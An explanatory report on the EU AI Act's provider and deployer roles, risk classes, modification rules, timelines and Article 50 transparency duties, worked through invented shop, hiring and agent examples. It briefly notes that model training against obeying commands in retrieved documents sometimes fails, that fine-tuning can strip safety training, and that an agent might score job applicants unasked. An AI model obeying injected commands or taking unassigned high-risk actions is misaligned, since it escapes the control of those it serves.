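# Transparency and human oversight duties of providers and deployers under the EU AI Act

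## The parties, the risk classes and how an AI answer is produced

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties have begun to apply in stages since then. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), called the "Digital Omnibus on AI" or the Omnibus, changed parts of the Act, including its timetable. The Act covers the sale and use of AI systems in the EU, and it also applies to firms elsewhere when people in the EU use their systems' output. It does not cover purely military uses or research before a product reaches the market.

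Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. Providers develop an AI system, or have one developed, and put it on the market or into service under their own name or trademark. Deployers use an AI system under their own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes. Article 3 defines both terms, and Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the amended text, reproduces the article in full. A shopper who types a question into a chatbot at home is neither. Article 3 has no name for this person, but "user" describes them adequately. It also has no definition for a job applicant whose CV a machine ranks, although Article 2 brings "affected persons" located in the EU within the Act's scope.

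### Models and systems

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the working product built around the model. *Recital 97* (artificialintelligenceact.eu), one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's binding articles, states that models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface, to become systems.

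The distinction between models and systems matters because the duties to inform people and to keep humans in charge apply to systems. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that Article 50, the main transparency article, applies to chatbots and image generators but not explicitly to the models inside them. These Article 50 Guidelines are non-binding; only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. A company that builds a chatbot on its own model has the duties for both models and systems.

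### The risk classes

In its overview of the Act, the European Commission sorts AI systems into four classes: unacceptable risk, high risk, transparency risk, and minimal or no risk. A system's class depends on what its provider intends it to do, so the same model can be used in a video game, a shop's virtual assistant and a recruitment tool, and each product will be in a different class.

**Prohibited practices.** Article 5 contains the outright bans. The Commission counts nine:

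- harmful manipulation and deception
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities
- social scoring
- predicting that an individual will commit a crime, from profiling alone
- scraping facial images indiscriminately to build recognition databases
- emotion recognition at work and in education
- biometric categorisation to infer traits such as religion or political opinion
- real-time biometric identification in public places for law enforcement
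- generating intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material

Some of these bans have exceptions. Police may, for instance, use real-time identification to search for abduction victims. The ban on manipulation is the most relevant to everyday chatbots, but it applies only if a system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

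**High-risk systems.** These are lawful, but their providers and deployers must meet requirements on risk management, data quality, logging, documentation, information for deployers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk in two ways, both set out on the European Commission's *Article 6* page. First, it can be a product covered by the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as a lift or toy, or a safety component of one, if those laws require a third party to assess the product before sale. The Omnibus narrowed this route, so a system that only adds convenience or efficiency counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger health and safety. Second, it can have a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight sensitive areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice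 and democratic processes.

The **transparency risk** class covers systems that people might mistake for a human, or whose output they might mistake for authentic. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, traces the rule on chatbots to the risk of impersonation or deceit. Under Article 50, providers must tell people they are dealing with AI and must mark synthetic content so that machines can detect it, while deployers must disclose emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deep fakes and some AI-written text. This class overlaps with the others, so calling it a "level" is slightly misleading. The European Commission notes in its guidelines that a system under Article 50 may also be high-risk or even unlawful. A recruitment chatbot that interviews applicants and scores their answers would be subject to both the Article 50 duties and the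 high-risk ones.

Everything else, such as spam filters and most AI in video games, is minimal risk. This class is almost free of rules. Article 4 still requires providers and deployers of any AI system to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, although the Commission describes the class as having no rules.

The rules for general-purpose AI models stand outside the four risk levels. The legislature added them after the first draft, when generative AI was spreading rapidly. A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other firms can build it into many products. EU Reporter (2025) describes the Commission's working test as more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) in training, plus the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. Makers of such models must document them, give information to firms that build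 on them, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. The law presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a "systemic risk", meaning one that could spread widely through the products built on the model. According to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, makers of these models must also evaluate them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Of these documents, only the training summary is for the general public.

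### From instruction to output

In an invented example, Firm A makes a general-purpose model and sells access to it over the internet. Firm B builds a shopping assistant on the model and sells it to retailers under its own brand. Shop C, which sells outdoor equipment, puts the assistant on its website and edits the assistant's system instructions. Customer D, who is planning a week's walk in wet weather, asks the assistant which boots to buy.

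The system instructions are in place before D types anything. They are ordinary sentences that B's software sends to the model along with each question. B's part might give the assistant a name and tell it to keep to the subject of shopping. C has added a line telling it to recommend the shop's own brand first wherever a suitable product exists. (Despite the similar name, the "instructions for use" in the Act are something else: the manual that the provider of a high-risk system gives to deployers.)

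D's message goes first to B's software. The software may correct or translate the message, remove personal details, or rewrite it as a better search query. It may pick one of several models, for example by sending easy questions to a cheaper one. It will often also search a collection of documents, in this case C's catalogue, size guides and customer reviews, and copy the passages that best match the question.

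The software then joins the system instructions, the earlier conversation, the copied passages and D's question into one long text and sends it to the model. The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats this until the answer is complete. Anything in the joined text can influence the answer. Developers train models to give system instructions priority over a user's message, and to treat retrieved documents as information and not obey commands inside them, but this training sometimes fails. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before the answer, and the product may hide or summarise it.

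One filter might stop D's message before it reaches the model, and another might block the answer or replace it with a stock refusal. Recital 12 of the Omnibus includes several of these layers, namely safe prompt design, runtime prompt guardrails and content filtering, among the measures that could stop a system from generating intimate images without consent. The list concerns the new ban on such systems and the related ban on child abuse material, and does not extend to shop assistants that steer customers towards a brand.

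D sees very little of this process. Products differ, but a typical arrangement would look like this:

| Part of the process | Who controls it | What D usually sees |
|---|---|---|
| System instructions | B, then C | Nothing |
| D's message as typed | D | All of it |
| D's message as the model receives it | B | Nothing |
| Retrieved documents | C supplies them, B's software selects | Sometimes a link or a quotation |
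| Choice of model | B, from what A offers | Sometimes a name |
| Intermediate reasoning | A's model writes it, A and B decide what to show | Nothing, or a summary |
| Filters | A and B | Only their effect, such as a refusal |
| Final answer | All of the above shape it | All of it |

If the assistant recommends C's own boots, D cannot tell from the screen whether the customer reviews or C's added line led to the recommendation. The Act's terms do little to distinguish the two. Article 3 defines "input data" as data that a system receives or acquires and from which it produces an output. This covers D's question and the reviews, and arguably C's line too. The article has no separate term for system instructions.

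### A system that the affected person never touches

Unlike D, who knows there is an assistant to ask, a job applicant may not know that an AI system is involved. Suppose an employer buys a CV-screening system from a software company. The system compares each application with the job description and gives it a score. A recruiter sees the ranked list and invites the people at the top. The applicant sends a CV and, some weeks later, receives an invitation or a rejection. The European Commission uses nearly the same example to explain the two main roles, with the developer of a CV-screening tool as the provider and a bank that uses it as the deployer.

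Annex III covers AI systems that analyse and filter job applications or evaluate candidates, so this system is high-risk unless an exception applies. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or does preparatory work for an assessment. Software that sorts applications into folders by job title might qualify, but software that scores applicants almost certainly would not. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, and profiling in EU data protection law includes the automated evaluation of a person's likely performance at work. A provider who relies on the exception must document the reasoning and register the system. The Commission should have issued guidance for borderline cases by 2 February 2026, but its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were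 still a draft that summer, with a consultation open until 23 July.

### When the duties apply

The dates below follow Articles 111 and 113 as the Omnibus amended them.

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The first eight prohibitions; AI literacy |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking by systems on the market before 2 August 2026; the ban on AI for non-consensual intimate images and child abuse material |
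| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for Annex I products |

The extra four months in Article 50 applied only to marking, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* confirms. If firm B launched its assistant in spring 2026, it had until December to mark the text the assistant generates, but from 2 August it had to make sure that customers knew they were talking to an AI system. The legislature allowed the extra time so that providers could adapt without disrupting the market (recital 38 of the Omnibus).

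The delay for high-risk systems is much longer. Annex III duties were due on 2 August 2026 and moved back by sixteen months; Annex I duties moved back by a year. In recitals 2 and 40, the European Parliament and Council explain that guidance was late, as were the technical standards that show providers how to meet the requirements. Member states were also slow to set up the authorities and assessment arrangements that the regulatory system needs. The Parliament and Council concluded that keeping the original date would have put the effective start of the rules at risk and raised compliance costs without justification.

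The point about standards is well supported, since CEN and CENELEC, the European standardisation bodies, missed their August 2025 deadline. Standards are voluntary, but a provider who follows them is legally presumed to comply, and without them each provider has to work out alone what "appropriate" oversight or accuracy means. The argument for delay is weaker for some of the duties on deployers. An employer needs no technical standard to tell applicants that software helps to rank them, yet that duty also moved to December 2027. Recital 40 calls on the Commission to have the supporting measures ready in time, but the new dates are fixed, so the duties will start even if the measures are late.

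The high-risk duties may never apply to some systems. Under Article 111(2), a system that was already on the market before the relevant date is covered only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Recital 39 extends this exemption to every unit of the same type and model, provided that the provider lawfully sold or put into service at least one unit before that date. A private employer could therefore buy a CV-screening system in 2029 and owe applicants none of the high-risk duties, because the vendor sold the first copy in 2027 and has not significantly changed the design since. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Neither Article 111(2) nor recital 39 contains a test for when a change is significant, which is a problem for software whose vendors may replace the underlying model several times a year.

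## Who is the provider and who is the deployer

A firm can have different roles for different products. A bank may be the provider of a chatbot that its own engineers built and the deployer of a CV-screening tool that it bought. Most firms can work out their role quickly, but this is harder when a customer changes a system it bought, and many AI systems can be changed just by typing a sentence.

### What makes a provider

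Article 3(3) covers people, companies, public authorities and any other body, and it applies to general-purpose models as well as AI systems. A provider need not do the development itself. A retailer that pays a contractor to build its chatbot meets the development part of the definition.

The provider must also place the system or model on the market, or put the system into service, under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges money. Placing on the market means supplying a system or model in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. A provider puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use or uses it itself for the first time.

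Under the European Commission's Article 50 Guidelines, a public authority that builds a chatbot for its own use, for example, is a provider even though it sells nothing. A firm outside the EU can also be a provider, but the Commission would not apply the transparency duties to it merely because someone used its output in the EU in a way the firm could not foresee or had not authorised.

### What makes a deployer

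Under Article 3(4), a deployer uses an AI system "under its authority". Deployers, like providers, can be public bodies. In the Commission's reading, a firm has authority over a system if it takes responsibility for the decision to use it and for how the system and its output are used. The firm does not need technical control. For example, a shop that rents an assistant and has never seen its code is still a deployer, because the shop decided to offer the assistant to customers and chose its task.

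When a company uses a system, the company is the deployer, and the employees who follow its instructions are not separate deployers. The company is still the deployer when freelancers or contractors operate the system on its behalf.

A company that commissions an advertisement is not a deployer if it leaves the agency to decide whether and how to use AI. But a client that asks for an AI-generated version of a particular actor and approves each draft is making the decisions the Commission has in mind, so it might well be a deployer alongside the agency.

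Online platforms and broadcasters that only pass on other people's AI-generated content are not deployers, even if they label it. The Commission encourages them to preserve existing labels, but the Act does not require this.

Anyone who regularly earns money from an activity is acting professionally, even without a company, so the exception for personal use does not apply to that activity. A student who has a chatbot write homework falls within the exception, as does a private person who posts a deep fake on social media. The provider of the tool still has its own duties in both cases.

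One firm can also be both the provider and the deployer of the same system. If a studio builds an image generator and uses it to make deep fakes, it must mark the images in a machine-readable format as the system's provider, and tell viewers that the images are AI-generated as its deployer.

In the boot-shop example, these tests give a fairly clear starting point. Firm A is the provider of a general-purpose model, firm B is the provider of the shopping assistant, and shop C is its deployer.

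### Becoming the provider of someone else's high-risk system

Article 25(1) allows for the possibility that a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party takes over the provider's role for a high-risk system. There are three ways for this to happen:

- **Own name.** The party puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market or in service.
- **Substantial modification.** The party makes a substantial modification to a high-risk system, and the system remains high-risk afterwards.
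- **Changed purpose.** The party changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, so that it becomes high-risk.

When a company puts its own name on another company's system, a contract can allocate the duties differently. For example, a software company might agree to remain responsible for a screening tool that a recruitment agency sells as its own. Article 25(1) has no such exception for a company that substantially modifies a system or changes its purpose.

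A conformity assessment is the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on sale. For recruitment tools, the provider carries out this check itself. Under Article 3(23), a change after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment, and if it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system. The modified system then needs a new assessment. EU guidance on product law allows the new provider to reuse tests and documents on aspects the change did not affect.

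*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) applies this definition to a hiring tool. In its example, a retailer buys a tool that the vendor assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then uses it to choose existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. Schnurr concludes that these changes are likely to be a substantial modification if the vendor had not anticipated them. The paper comes from the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank, and had support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in a high threshold for substantial modification.

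He then takes the changes apart, and the answer becomes much less certain:

| Change to the hiring tool | Why the answer is unclear |
|---|---|
| The retailer uses it for every advertised job | Same technology and same listed use, but more people affected |
| The retailer retrains it each year on recent applications | Routine maintenance, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups |
| The retailer changes the scoring weights and lowers the cut-off in the vendor's settings | No new code or data, but different people reach the shortlist |
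| The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model | An ordinary upgrade, but one that significantly affects accuracy |

Schnurr would like the Commission to set a threshold of significance for extending a tool to every advertised job. Article 3(23) has no such threshold for changes of purpose, so a strict reader could say that a tool assessed for shop assistants has a new purpose when it is used to rank accountants. But the definition also requires a change to the system. An employer who runs the same software on other applicants may only be breaking the instructions for use, which breaches the deployer's duties but does not make the employer a provider.

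Whether the other three changes make the retailer a provider depends heavily on the vendor's original assessment. If the vendor planned for yearly retraining and tested the tool across the whole range of weights that the settings allow, the retailer can make these changes and remain a deployer. Article 43(4) has a specific rule to this effect for systems that continue to learn in use. A vendor therefore has some choice over who bears the burden, because a broad assessment costs it more at the start, but a narrow one leaves customers at risk of becoming providers when they adjust the product.

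The definition also works poorly when one system's output is another's input. Schnurr describes a hospital tool that scores patients' surgical risk and passes the score to a ward alarm and a system that advises on anaesthesia, each from a different vendor. An update can improve the scoring tool and stay within its declared plan, yet give the other two systems inputs outside the range their vendors tested. The combined risk then changes even though no system has been substantially modified.

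### What the first provider must hand over

When a new provider takes over, the first provider is no longer the provider of that specific system, but Article 25(2) requires it to help the new one. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus, specified that the first provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, tell the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. The EU also added breaches of this duty to the infringements that carry fines.

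Schnurr complained in June 2026 that the scope of the help was undetermined. The new list partly resolves this, but it does not settle how far trade secrets limit what the new provider can ask for. The Act also does not appear to require a customer who modifies a system to tell the original provider, which may have thousands of customers and little idea what each does with its product.

However, under Article 25(2), a first provider owes no documents or cooperation if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. This is reasonable for a firm that never wanted its product used to assess job applicants, but it means that a customer who ignores the restriction takes on the provider's duties without the information needed to fulfil them.

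Article 25(4) may fill some of this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its parts to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The Omnibus expressly added AI models to the list of parts, so a firm in A's position cannot avoid this duty by arguing that it supplies only a model. The wording favours the new provider because it has no exception for suppliers that prohibit high-risk use, but Schnurr considers it unclear whether such a supplier still has to cooperate. The provider's access to help also depends on an agreement, which a supplier that prohibits the use has little reason to sign.

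### Becoming the provider of a general-purpose model

The rules above concern systems, but a firm that modifies a general-purpose model can separately become the provider of a new model, with documentation, copyright and training-summary duties. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, says the Commission's basic test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Because this is hard to judge directly, the Commission also treats a modification as likely to meet the test if it uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original model.

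By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token of training text. Suppose A trained a model with 70 billion parameters on 7 trillion tokens. That took 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (7 × 10¹²), or about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, so the one-third threshold is roughly 10²⁴. Firm B now fine-tunes the model by training it further on 20 million tokens of past conversations with shoppers. This takes 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2 × 10⁷), or 8.4 × 10¹⁸ operations, which is less than a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. B would need more than 2 trillion tokens to reach it.

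A modifier often cannot find out how much compute the original developer used. Freshfields, another law firm, says the threshold is then fixed at a third of 10²³ operations for an ordinary general-purpose model and a third of 10²⁵ for one with systemic risk. If B did not know A's figure, its threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²² operations, roughly a thirtieth of the one calculated above. B's fine-tuning would still be far below it.

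Published accounts differ on how much weight the one-third figure carries. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they exceed one third. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), also from a law firm, treats the figure as one possible indication among others, as CMS does. The difference would matter for a firm that fine-tunes a powerful model to remove its safety training, which takes very little compute but may greatly change the model's risk. That firm could be a provider on the law firms' reading but would not be one on the FAQ's. The law firms' reading fits the basic test better, since compute is only a substitute for measuring the change itself.

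Orrick also points out that the Commission does not explain what happens when several smaller modifications add up to one third over time. A modifier that becomes a provider has duties only for its modification, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). For example, B would have to document its own training on the shopping conversations but could leave documenting the original training to A.

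### Does editing the instructions change a firm's role?

The Act has no specific rule on system instructions, so editing them matters only if the edit meets one of the tests already described. An edit cannot realistically make anyone the provider of a new model, because instructions don't change the model's weights and use no training compute, however much they change its answers.

The position is more complicated for systems. The law firms' notes on modification concern fine-tuning, and Schnurr comes closest to addressing system prompts. He proposes that the Commission's guidance list the kinds of change that may affect a high-risk system's compliance, including "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". This wording would leave out an edit that only changes the tone. It might also leave out an edit that makes a hiring tool less fair without giving it new capabilities, such as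 an instruction to mark down gaps in employment. Omitting that second kind of edit would be a mistake if the list were exhaustive, because Article 3(23) depends on compliance and purpose, and a system can fail the requirements on accuracy or bias without gaining new capabilities. Schnurr's criteria elsewhere in the paper do cover significant changes in bias.

Shop C added a line telling the assistant to recommend the shop's own brand first. This does not make C a provider. Article 25(1) does not apply, because the assistant is not high-risk and recommending boots does not make it so. C did not develop the assistant and still offers it under B's brand. A deployer by definition has authority over how the system is used, which includes choosing what it promotes, and B designed the product so that shops could make that choice.

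This division is less clear if C's edit stops the assistant from disclosing that it is an AI. Suppose B's part of the instructions tells the assistant to introduce itself as an AI, the page has no other notice, and C overrides that instruction. The provider has the duty to inform customers. The Commission holds B responsible throughout the system's life, whoever deploys it, but only for the system "as placed on the market or put into service by that provider". C could argue that it is only a deployer, and B could argue that C's version is no longer B's system. B should probably have put the notice where C could not remove it, since Article 50(1) concerns how the system is designed. If C had to rewrite the software to remove the notice, it would be easier to argue that C had produced its own system.

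C may become the provider if it also puts its own brand on the assistant. Article 25(1) would make C the provider of a renamed high-risk system, but no equivalent provision covers a shopping assistant, so C's status depends on whether it "developed" the assistant or had it developed. The European Commission's Article 50 Guidelines say that a company becomes the provider of a new system if it modifies an existing generative system and puts it into service under its own name. They give new training data as an example of a modification, but do not say whether a page of instructions would be enough.

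Relabelling a system is arguably not enough on its own to make a business its provider. If it always were, the legislature would hardly have needed a separate rule for high-risk systems. A shop that changes the logo and adds one line therefore has a good case that it is still a deployer, provided that B can still be identified as the provider.

A tax adviser is probably a provider if they add three pages of instructions and a library of tax forms to a general chatbot, then sell subscriptions to the result under a new name. They have assembled a product and supplied it to customers under their own trademark. Article 3(3) requires no minimum amount of programming, and the instructions and documents distinguish the product from the underlying chatbot. The adviser therefore probably has to tell customers that they are dealing with AI. The chatbot's maker remains the provider of the original chatbot.

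Schnurr describes a company that licenses a general-purpose AI system and builds a recruitment tool by sending it CVs with a prepared prompt to get a ranked shortlist. He concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even without changing the technology, because it has changed the system's purpose to one listed in Annex III. An employer that writes "score each applicant from 1 to 10 against this job description" into a chatbot's standing instructions is doing much the same thing, even if it uses the result only internally.

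It is less clear whether an employer becomes a provider if it gives all its staff a general assistant and HR staff start using it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' qualifications, while still ranking the candidates by hand. Schnurr warns that a low threshold could turn very many deployers into providers. That concern is fair for summaries, but less persuasive once the comparison decides who gets an interview, whether or not a manager approved the practice.

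*Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a newsletter summary of the draft guidelines, reports that if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable, the system's intended purposes include high-risk uses unless the provider consistently excludes them. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them.

The vendor may remain the provider if its own marketing covered recruitment. Article 25(1) makes the employer a provider only if the system was not high-risk before the employer changed its purpose. If the vendor advertised its chatbot for every office task and showed it sorting CVs in a demonstration, the chatbot was arguably high-risk from the start. The vendor is then the provider of a high-risk system and the employer is a deployer. If the vendor had consistently ruled out recruitment, the employer's instruction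 to sort CVs would change the chatbot's purpose and make the employer the provider, and Article 25(2) would probably not require the vendor to help. An employer should therefore read the vendor's advertising before writing such an instruction.

AI agents plan and carry out tasks with little supervision, so they may take on a high-risk task that nobody assigned. For example, an agent asked to "fill the vacancy in the Lyon office" may decide to score the applicants, which is a high-risk task. Schnurr doubts that the rule on changed purposes suits such cases, because it assumes that someone made a deliberate choice.

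### Older systems and the grace period

Editing instructions also matters for older high-risk systems, because they lose their exemption under Article 111(2) if their design changes significantly. The vendor of an exempt CV-screening tool might therefore lose the exemption by rewriting the tool's instructions.

Recital 39 of the Omnibus is not quite consistent about how much change it allows. It first extends the exemption to further copies "as long as the design of that high-risk AI system remains unchanged", but then requires full compliance only after a "significant change". The second phrase matches the binding article and should prevail, so correcting a typo in the instructions would not end the exemption.

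Recital 177 of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification, so the test would be whether the change affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. But a substantial modification is also one the provider did not foresee in the initial conformity assessment, and a tool sold before the duties applied may never have had that assessment. An authority would then have to compare the new version with whatever records the vendor kept of the old one.

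Instructions should count as part of a tool's design for this purpose, because in a tool built on a general-purpose model they may be the only place where the vendor specifies what makes a good applicant. Replacing "assess relevant experience" with "assess personality from the style of the cover letter" changes what the tool measures, so it ought to count as a significant change in design even if the software is otherwise identical, while a request for shorter explanations ought not to. An instruction to give more weight to university degrees lies in between, and its effect on different groups of applicants would be better evidence of whether the change is significant than the number of words changed.

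A vendor might also make forty small edits in two years, none significant on its own, and end up with a different product. For substantial modifications, Schnurr suggests periodically reviewing whether a series of minor updates has amounted to a major one, though he would weigh this against the cost of compliance. The same review would make sense for the grace period, where the vendor has a stronger incentive to proceed in small steps because it could keep a complete exemption.

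If one employer rewrites its copy's instructions enough to change the design significantly, that copy should lose the exemption, and the employer may become its provider. The vendor's other customers presumably keep the exemption for their copies, since recital 39 ties it to the type and model that the vendor sells, but neither the recital nor the article addresses this point.

### Guidance still to come

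The Commission has promised guidelines that would address much of this. MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports that the Commission announced them on 4 December 2025. The list, which the European Office of Cyprus reproduces in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, includes one set on responsibilities along the value chain and another on substantial modification, both due in 2026.

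Neither set appears to have been published by early December 2026. Other items on the list have moved forward. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on a template for fundamental rights impact assessments until 15 January 2027. The high-risk duties for recruitment tools do not start until December 2027, but vendors are already writing the contracts and product restrictions that will decide who counts as the provider.

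## Telling people about AI interaction and AI-made content

Article 50 places two duties on providers and two on deployers, and they have applied since 2 August 2026. One product can trigger several of them. For example, if firm B's shopping assistant could also generate pictures, B would have to tell customers that they are dealing with AI and mark the pictures as synthetic.

| Paragraph | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they must do | Exceptions |
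|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50(1) | Providers of systems that interact directly with people | Anyone who interacts with the system | Design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI | The AI nature is obvious; systems that the law authorises for fighting crime, unless the public uses them to report crime |
| 50(2) | Providers of systems that generate or manipulate audio, images, video or text | Anyone exposed to the content | Mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable | Standard editing; no substantial change to the deployer's input; authorised crime-fighting |
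| 50(3) | Deployers of emotion recognition or biometric categorisation | People exposed to the system | Tell them that the system is operating | Systems that the law permits for fighting crime |
| 50(4), deep fakes | Deployers | The audience | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the content | Authorised crime-fighting; a lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| 50(4), text | Deployers who publish text to inform the public on matters of public interest | Readers | Disclose that AI generated or manipulated the text | Human review plus editorial responsibility; authorised crime-fighting |

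Article 50(5) requires the information given to people to be clear and distinguishable, to meet any accessibility rules that already apply to the product, and to reach them no later than their first interaction or exposure. A notice in a manual or under several layers of menus would fail because people can easily miss it.

Most of the detail comes from the Commission's Article 50 Guidelines. The Commission approved their content on 20 July but postponed formal adoption until the translations were ready, and stated that the Guidelines would apply only once adopted (European Commission, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission*, 2026). It adopted them in November. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), a web page last updated on 5 November, offers the text in 23 languages and mentions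 no change from the July version. The duties therefore applied for about three months before the Guidelines formally did, but this made little practical difference because the Guidelines are non-binding and firms could read them from July.

### Dealing with an AI system

Article 50(1) covers a product if it is an AI system intended to interact directly with natural persons. The European Commission explains each element of this test in the Guidelines. An out-of-office email is not covered because it is not AI. Interaction means that information or actions pass in both directions, so a spam filter or a face-recognition gate does not interact. A single question and answer can be enough, and the system may start the exchange. Direct interaction usually happens in real time or close to it. The requirement of natural persons excludes systems that communicate only with other machines.

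The boot shop's assistant clearly meets all four. The CV-screening system does not, because applicants never exchange anything with it, so Article 50(1) does not entitle them to be told about it.

It is harder to tell whether the disclosure duty covers simple tools. The Commission accepts that one prompt and one reply can be an interaction, yet it excludes "single-turn route-planning tools", probably because it also requires a "genuine conversational or responsive character", which a route drawn on a map lacks. A route planner that answered in sentences and explained why the valley path would be drier would be hard to distinguish from a chatbot.

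If an employee of shop C uses AI to help write replies and sends them personally, the shop does not have to notify the customer, because the customer is dealing with the employee. But a firm is not exempt merely because a person could step in. When a chat mixes human and AI replies, the firm must disclose the AI ones unless the customer's main contact is a person who has properly reviewed and sent them. An employee who approves forty suggested replies with one click has probably not reviewed them properly.

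#### What counts as notice

Providers can choose the form of the notice, but it must explicitly tell people that they are dealing with something artificial and non-human. The Commission's examples give a fairly clear idea of where the line is:

| Notice | Enough by itself? |
|---|---|
| A prominent banner: "You are interacting with an AI system" | Yes |
| A first message in which the chatbot states that it is based on AI | Yes |
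| A spoken statement at the start of a phone call | Yes |
| A distinctive tone at the start of a phone call | No |
| A clause in the terms and conditions | No |
| A watermark that the user cannot perceive | No |
| The word "assistant" | No |
| "Services on this website use AI" | No |
| "This system uses LLMs" | No |

If firm B called its product "Trail Assistant" and gave it a photograph of a smiling guide, B would need to add a more explicit notice. Notices must also suit children, older people and people with disabilities if these groups are likely to use the system, as they are with almost any system open to the general public.

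One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects periodic reminders where the risks are greater, as with AI companions, services for vulnerable people, and advice on health, money or law. It also wants providers to avoid "banner blindness", where people see so many notices that they stop reading them. In every context, the system must disclose that it is an AI if someone asks or seems confused about it.

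According to recital 132, the notice is meant to help people decide how far to trust the system and avoid relying on it too much. It helps only modestly, because D learns that a machine is recommending the boots but not why. Whether Article 50 covers hidden instructions at all is a separate question.

#### When AI is obvious

A provider need not tell people they are interacting with an AI system if this is obvious to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect". This standard comes from EU consumer law. The provider first works out who is likely to use the system, including people outside its target audience, and then considers what an average member of that group would notice.

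The Commission would confine the exception for obvious AI to cases where "almost no doubt" remains. People may know that chatbots exist and still fail to recognise one. Its examples of obvious AI include a coding assistant available only to professional developers and an internal helpdesk for trained staff. It would not count a helpdesk chatbot on an online platform or a robotic pet that looks and behaves much like a real animal.

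For products open to the public, the Commission goes further and rules out the exception if vulnerable people may use the system and its nature is less obvious to them. Characters in a single-player video game qualify only because their nature is obvious to vulnerable players too. This test is arguably stricter than the Act, which refers to a reasonably observant person, and it would exclude many consumer chatbots, including those whose users chose them because they are AI. Few providers are likely to contest it in court, since complying takes only one line of text. Consumer law may in any case require a trader to disclose a service's AI functions before the customer signs up, even if they are obvious.

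The exception for crime-fighting allows an AI undercover agent to conceal that it is AI if the law authorises its use, with safeguards for other people's rights. The exception does not cover police chatbots that take crime reports from the public.

#### Agents that contact other people

AI agents can contact people who never chose to use them. Suppose D asks an agent to book rooms along the walking route, and it telephones an inn. The Commission says the agent must disclose both that it is AI and on whose behalf it is acting. Providers often cannot know in advance whether an agent will interact with people. In those cases, they should design the agent to identify itself wherever such interaction is reasonably likely. The agent must also identify itself to D at key steps, such as when it asks for authorisation or reports back.

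The duty to name the person behind the agent has a weaker legal basis than the duty to disclose that it is AI. Article 50(1) requires only that people know they are interacting with an AI system. The Commission argues that they also need to know who delegated authority to the agent and who is accountable for the consequences. This makes sense for an innkeeper who wants to know whom to charge if nobody arrives, but a court could decide that the Commission's Guidelines go beyond the article.

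The Guidelines also leave open how precise the disclosure must be. The agent might have to give D's name at the start of the call, or it might only need to say "a customer" until the inn confirms that it has a room. The first option protects the innkeeper better but discloses D's personal data to every inn that turns out to be full. The Commission mentions the EU's digital identity wallets as one way to verify who an agent is, though this would not help much on the telephone.

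### Marking AI-made content

People often see AI-made content outside the system that made it, where a notice in a chat window does not appear. Article 50(2) therefore requires providers to mark the content itself. DLA Piper (2026), a law firm, distinguishes marking, which embeds a technical signal such as a watermark, from labelling, which is a notice that people can see, and Article 50(2) requires only marking.

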